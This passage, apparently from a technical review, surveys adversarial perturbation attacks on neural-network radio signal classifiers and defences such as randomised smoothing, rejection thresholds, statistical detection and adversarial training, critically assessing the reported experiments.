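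Modulations with more closely spaced symbols have more bit errors under the attack, because a smaller shift turns one symbol into another. Even without noise, 8PSK has bit errors at a PSR of −8 dB, so hiding it well requires error correction. QAM16 without noise has about 16% of its bits wrong at a PSR of −4 dB and 25% at 0 dB. At those powers the attack is counterproductive, because noise alone would make the eavesdropper less accurate at the same bit error rate.

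An intended receiver that cooperates with the transmitter may be able to partly avoid this drawback. In *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (Yuan and Sahay, 2025), such a receiver filters out the perturbation before using the signal.

Errors in the eavesdropper's processing weaken the attack too. An eavesdropper doesn't know where the transmitter's 128-sample pieces begin. At a PSR of −12 dB, starting four samples (half a symbol) late raised the network's accuracy by 20%, although the same shift hardly affected unperturbed signals. Shifts of more than one symbol weakened the attack only slightly further.

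Frequency errors had a similar effect. The smallest offset tested, 0.1% of the sample rate, raised accuracy on perturbed signals by about 10%, even though the network had learned to handle offsets ten times as large. This offset rotates the signal by 46° over 128 samples. The perturbation rotates with it, so the two stay aligned, but the network receives a different input from the one the transmitter used to compute the gradient. Each test combined noise with at most one of these errors, so their joint effect is unknown.

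### Late perturbations and fading links

A separate attacker has to overhear the signal before perturbing it. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals* (Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, 2024) simulates this with different channels to the attacker and the target, and with a delay before the perturbation arrives. If the delay is long enough, a perturbation computed for one input lands on the next. The attacker also trains its own network, and the attack was weaker even when that network differed from the target only in its random starting weights. The experiments used the sign method, PGD and DeepFool against networks that identify modulations or protocols. Low-power perturbations reduced accuracy significantly despite channel impairments, misalignment and gaps in the attacker's transmission.

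*Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (November 2026) tests a wider range of link conditions. It attacks autoencoder links with a single perturbation meant to make the decoding network fail on as many messages as possible. A genetic algorithm searches for this perturbation by keeping a population of 100 candidates and repeatedly combining and altering the best ones. The fast gradient method supplies some of the initial candidates.

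When the attacker knew the decoder fully, this search did better than gradient-based attacks but took much longer. On a link that sends four bits in seven samples, its perturbations at a PSR of −2 dB caused errors in about 20% of blocks at moderate noise levels, compared with about 0.9% for Gaussian jamming of the same power. At that PSR, the search caused roughly two to six times as many block errors as the gradient-based attacks.

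Noise can make such a search look more successful than it is. When the algorithm judged each candidate on one noise sample per message, the best candidate seemed to cause errors in 68% of blocks, but on fresh noise it caused errors in 24%. Using ten noise samples made the estimate more accurate, lowering it to 39%, but did not clearly improve the attack, which still caused errors in about 25% of blocks on fresh noise.

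An attacker without access to the decoder can train several surrogate links, evolve perturbations for all of them together, and extract the main direction the perturbations share. With the energy per bit 14 dB above the noise level, perturbations from four surrogates caused errors in 0.05% of blocks, and those from ten caused errors in 1.4%. Using 14 surrogates brought no further gain.

The study then tested this surrogate-based attack under several kinds of fading, channel estimation errors, timing and frequency offsets, path loss, and a combination of impairments. The perturbation, transmitted at a PSR of −6 dB, raised the block error rate in every condition, but only slightly when path loss was severe. These links use blocks of 5 to 11 samples, so the results may not carry over to modulation classifiers with inputs of 128 or 1,024 samples. The study leaves tests on real radios to future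 work.

### A test between real radios

Xie and colleagues also studied a transmitter that hides its own modulation. Their iterative attack searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that causes a misclassification. Each round updates the perturbation's direction with a gradient step, then shortens the perturbation by 5% if the network is wrong or lengthens it by 5% if the network is right. The target, a residual network that distinguishes the 24 modulations of RML2018.01a, identified about 94% of unperturbed signals.

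On stored signals, 100 rounds reduced accuracy to almost zero at a PSR of about −20 dB. The same perturbations were fragile in simulated channel noise, which Xie and colleagues attribute to their being too small and too specific. Ten rounds followed by a tenfold increase in amplitude worked better, reducing accuracy to about 15% at a PSR of about −10 dB. Ten rounds can change the perturbation's length only by a factor between 0.60 and 1.63, so this version hardly searches for the smallest perturbation and instead finds a direction, then relies on extra power to survive the noise.

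The radios send signals with 8-bit precision. In simulation, rounding to 8 bits lowered accuracy on unperturbed signals to about 80% and raised accuracy on perturbed signals from 15% to about 22%.

For the hardware test, they joined the perturbed signals into one long transmission, sent it between software-defined radios, and split the received signal into separate inputs for the network. At high SNR, the network identified about 80% of the unperturbed signals and about 15% of the perturbed ones. They cite an earlier experiment by another team that reduced accuracy only to 40–50%, but don't say whether it also used real radios.

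This is good evidence that a perturbation can survive real transmitting and receiving hardware, but the conditions favoured the attack. The transmitter knew the eavesdropper's network. The team also probably split the received signal at its original boundaries, in which case the attack would have avoided the timing errors that weakened it in the simulation by Flowers and colleagues. Xie and colleagues do not give the distance between the radios. They infer from the low PSR that the intended receiver can still read the message, but they report no bit error rates. The test used an iterative attack, so it does not show how well a single gradient step would work. Because the signal and perturbation travelled together, it also leaves open whether a separate attacker could measure a channel well enough to use a matched filter.

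### Adding noise on purpose

A defence can look strong just because the attacker didn't account for it. In the most informative tests, the attacker computes perturbations against the complete defended system, including any detector or filter.

Kim's defence relies on the fact that noise can undo a perturbation. The defender expands the training set with several copies of each signal, each with different Gaussian noise. With ten copies and a noise standard deviation σ of 0.001 or 0.005, the classifier was more accurate than an ordinary one at every perturbation power tested. Stronger noise lowered accuracy against weak perturbations but raised it against strong ones. Kim notes that the training set is small compared with the number of weights, so part of the benefit probably comes from having more training data.

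Randomised smoothing also adds noise when the classifier is in use. For each received signal, the defender makes 20 noisy copies, classifies them all and counts how many fall in each class. A statistical test then checks whether the leading class could have beaten the runner-up by chance. If the lead is too small for 95% confidence, the classifier abstains.

In one of Kim's two examples, an attacker perturbed a QAM64 signal so that the network labelled it QAM16. The network's labels for the 20 noisy copies split 14 to 6 in favour of QAM64. If two classes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 11.5% of the time. That is above the 5% limit, so the classifier abstained even though the majority was right. A 15 to 5 split would have been enough for it to answer. In the other example, an attacker disguised a QAM64 signal as 8PSK, but the network labelled all 20 copies QAM64,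 so the classifier answered correctly.

Winning the vote does not show that the label is correct. It shows, with 95% confidence, which class the network chooses most often when noise is added to this particular signal. Protection against an attacker requires a further result, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019. If the leading class has a probability of at least p under the noise, and p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

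σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the most likely class. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. The limit applies to the perturbation that arrives at the receiver, whatever power the attacker used to send it.

Twenty votes can certify only a very short perturbation. Even if they are unanimous, the 95% lower bound on p is 0.86, which gives a length of 1.08σ. The noise added to an input of 256 numbers is typically 16σ long, so the certified perturbation has about 23 dB less power than the added noise. According to Kim, the added noise raises the signal's noise level only slightly, so it must be much weaker than the noise already in the signal. The guarantee therefore covers only perturbations with a PNR well below −23 dB, which are far weaker than the attacks Kim simulates. With 1,000 unanimous votes, the certified length would still be only about 2.7σ.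 For stronger perturbations, the only evidence of protection is measured accuracy.

Kim does not say whether the attacker recomputed the perturbations for the network trained with noise, or whether the attacker accounted for the vote. An attacker who knew about the vote could average the gradient over many noisy copies and push the signal further past the boundary. Two examples are also too few to estimate well how often the classifier would abstain.

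Flowers and colleagues suggest a related defence, in which the receiver classifies the same signal several times with different timing and frequency offsets. These offsets tend to make perturbations ineffective, while normal signals mostly keep their labels. Each extra version requires another pass through the network, which may be too much computation for a small radio that monitors a wide band.

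### Rejecting suspicious signals

A receiver can also refuse to label signals that look unusual. In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024) pass the features from VT-CNN2's last hidden layer to a support vector machine. Its scores depend on the distance to training examples, so a signal with unfamiliar features tends to get a low score for every class. If the highest score is below a threshold, the receiver rejects the signal. They also add noise to the training signals and soften the labels, giving the correct class a target of about 0.91 instead of 1, to discourage overconfidence.

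The attacker in this test did adapt, using the gradient of the support vector machine's scores. The attack succeeded only if the receiver gave the signal a wrong label with a score above the threshold. In the table, a perturbed signal counts as handled correctly if the receiver rejects it or labels it correctly.

| Modulation | PNR −10 dB, no defence | PNR −10 dB, with rejection | PNR 0 dB, no defence | PNR 0 dB, with rejection |
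|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 64.4% | 65.5% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| QPSK | 1.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 8PSK | 1.2% | 54.4% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| QAM64 | 12.7% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 34.4% |
| PAM4 | 86.3% | 82.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% |
| AM-SSB | 16.5% | 98.5% | 0.1% | 59.2% |

The defence helps most modulations, but it nearly fails for BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK when the perturbation is as strong as the noise. The large improvement for AM-SSB means little, since that class contains only noise in this dataset. The paper's conclusion refers to real radio signals, but the dataset is simulated.

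Counting rejections as successes also understates the attacker's gains. An eavesdropper who rejects a signal avoids wasting effort on the wrong demodulation, but the transmitter has still kept its modulation secret. The threshold makes the receiver reject 10% of the unperturbed signals it would otherwise have classified correctly.

The attacker adapted to the defence but used only single-step attacks. The same team's later transformer-based detector stopped these far better than it stopped multi-step PGD attacks, so the rejection system may also be weak against PGD.

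*A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) tested rejection against a single perturbation used for all signals. The attacker again knew the defence and built the perturbation from 50 signals, repeatedly adding steps that pushed those signals past both the decision boundary and the rejection threshold. At a PNR of 0 dB, the defence raised accuracy by almost 20%. The test applied the perturbation directly to stored signals, so it did not include fading or timing errors.

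### Detecting an attack from its statistics

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, look for evidence of an attack that would survive transmission. They use the peak-to-average power ratio, which is a signal's highest power divided by its average power. Each modulation has a typical range for this ratio, and a perturbation can shift it. The ratio stays the same if a channel weakens every sample equally, but echoes can change it because delayed copies of the signal overlap and create new peaks. The paper's subtitle mentions physical robustness, but the experiment added sign perturbations to stored synthetic signals, so it did not test whether the ratio survives transmission.

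The detector compares two groups of signals and estimates how likely a difference as large as the one observed would be if both came from the same distribution. With 50 signals per group, the p-value was 0.00003 for attacked BPSK but 0.24 for attacked QAM16, which is no evidence of an attack. With 200 signals, the QAM16 value fell to 0.014. The method can therefore detect a sustained attack but cannot identify a single perturbed signal. Small groups also produced a false alarm, with a p-value of 0.004 for two groups of 50 unperturbed BPSK signals.

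A similar test on the classifier's output probabilities separated attacked signals from unattacked ones much more clearly. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller warn that the channel itself may change those probabilities. The attacker did not adapt to either test, but could try by adding to the attack's loss a penalty for unusual peaks or probabilities.

Yuan and Sahay take the eavesdropper's side in a different task, identifying individual Wi-Fi devices by their hardware imperfections. The transmitter computes perturbations on the intended receiver's network and relies on them to fool the eavesdropper's network too. As a defence, the eavesdropper classifies a representation of how the signal's frequencies change over time, where the perturbations mostly fall in regions that matter little for classification. On a real-world dataset, this made the eavesdropper about as accurate as the intended receiver.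 Yuan and Sahay note that this result assumes the transmitter doesn't know about the defence. One that did could compute the perturbation through the same time-frequency transformation.

### Learning to reconstruct the signal first

An autoencoder can also make a classifier more robust by learning a compressed version of normal signals that leaves out unimportant details. In *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training*, Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues (2019) trained an autoencoder to compress 2,048 input numbers to 256 and reconstruct the original from them. They then copied the weights of its compressing half into a classifier for four modulations.

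The resulting classifier resisted the sign method better than an ordinarily trained one, both when the attacker used its actual weights and when the attacker used a separately trained network of the same design. However, the main results again come from a single-step attack. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic's later defence, which places an autoencoder in front of the classifier, held up much better against the sign method than against PGD, a multi-step attack, so the earlier results may also overstate the protection.

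The pre-training also made attacks harder to detect, because it brought the classifier's outputs for attacked signals closer to those for normal ones. With groups of 50 signals, the test on output probabilities easily separated attacked signals from normal ones for the ordinary classifier. For the pre-trained classifier, the p-values were 0.16 for QPSK and 0.5 for 8PSK, too high to indicate an attack. A receiver that combines the two defences would therefore need much larger groups of signals to detect an attack.

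### Adversarial training for radio classifiers

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller also trained a classifier for four modulations on perturbed signals. Its accuracy under the sign method at ε = 0.1 rose from 48% to 77%, while accuracy on clean signals stayed above 99%. As with images, a single-step test cannot show whether the improvement is real robustness or gradient masking.

Dong and colleagues train only after detecting an attack. Their method estimates how much each received number helps or harms the classification. It does this with Shapley values, which come from game theory and average a player's contribution over all possible teams. The method removes the positions with negative Shapley values, then fine-tunes the classifier on perturbed signals with the same positions removed. In their simulations, it was more accurate than the defences they tested it against, especially under strong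 attacks. The attacks they describe target the classifier's loss and do not try to evade the detector or spread the damage over positions that the method would keep.

A classifier trained at one perturbation strength may do poorly at another. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler train several classifiers, each on perturbations of a different strength, and use another network to estimate the strength of an incoming attack and choose a classifier. They report accuracy 30% to 50% higher than with conventional adversarial training, and gains even when the attacker has perfect knowledge of the defender. The estimator is also a neural network, so an attacker could try to make a strong perturbation look weak so that the signal goes to the wrong classifier. A full test would have to attack the estimator and the classifiers together.
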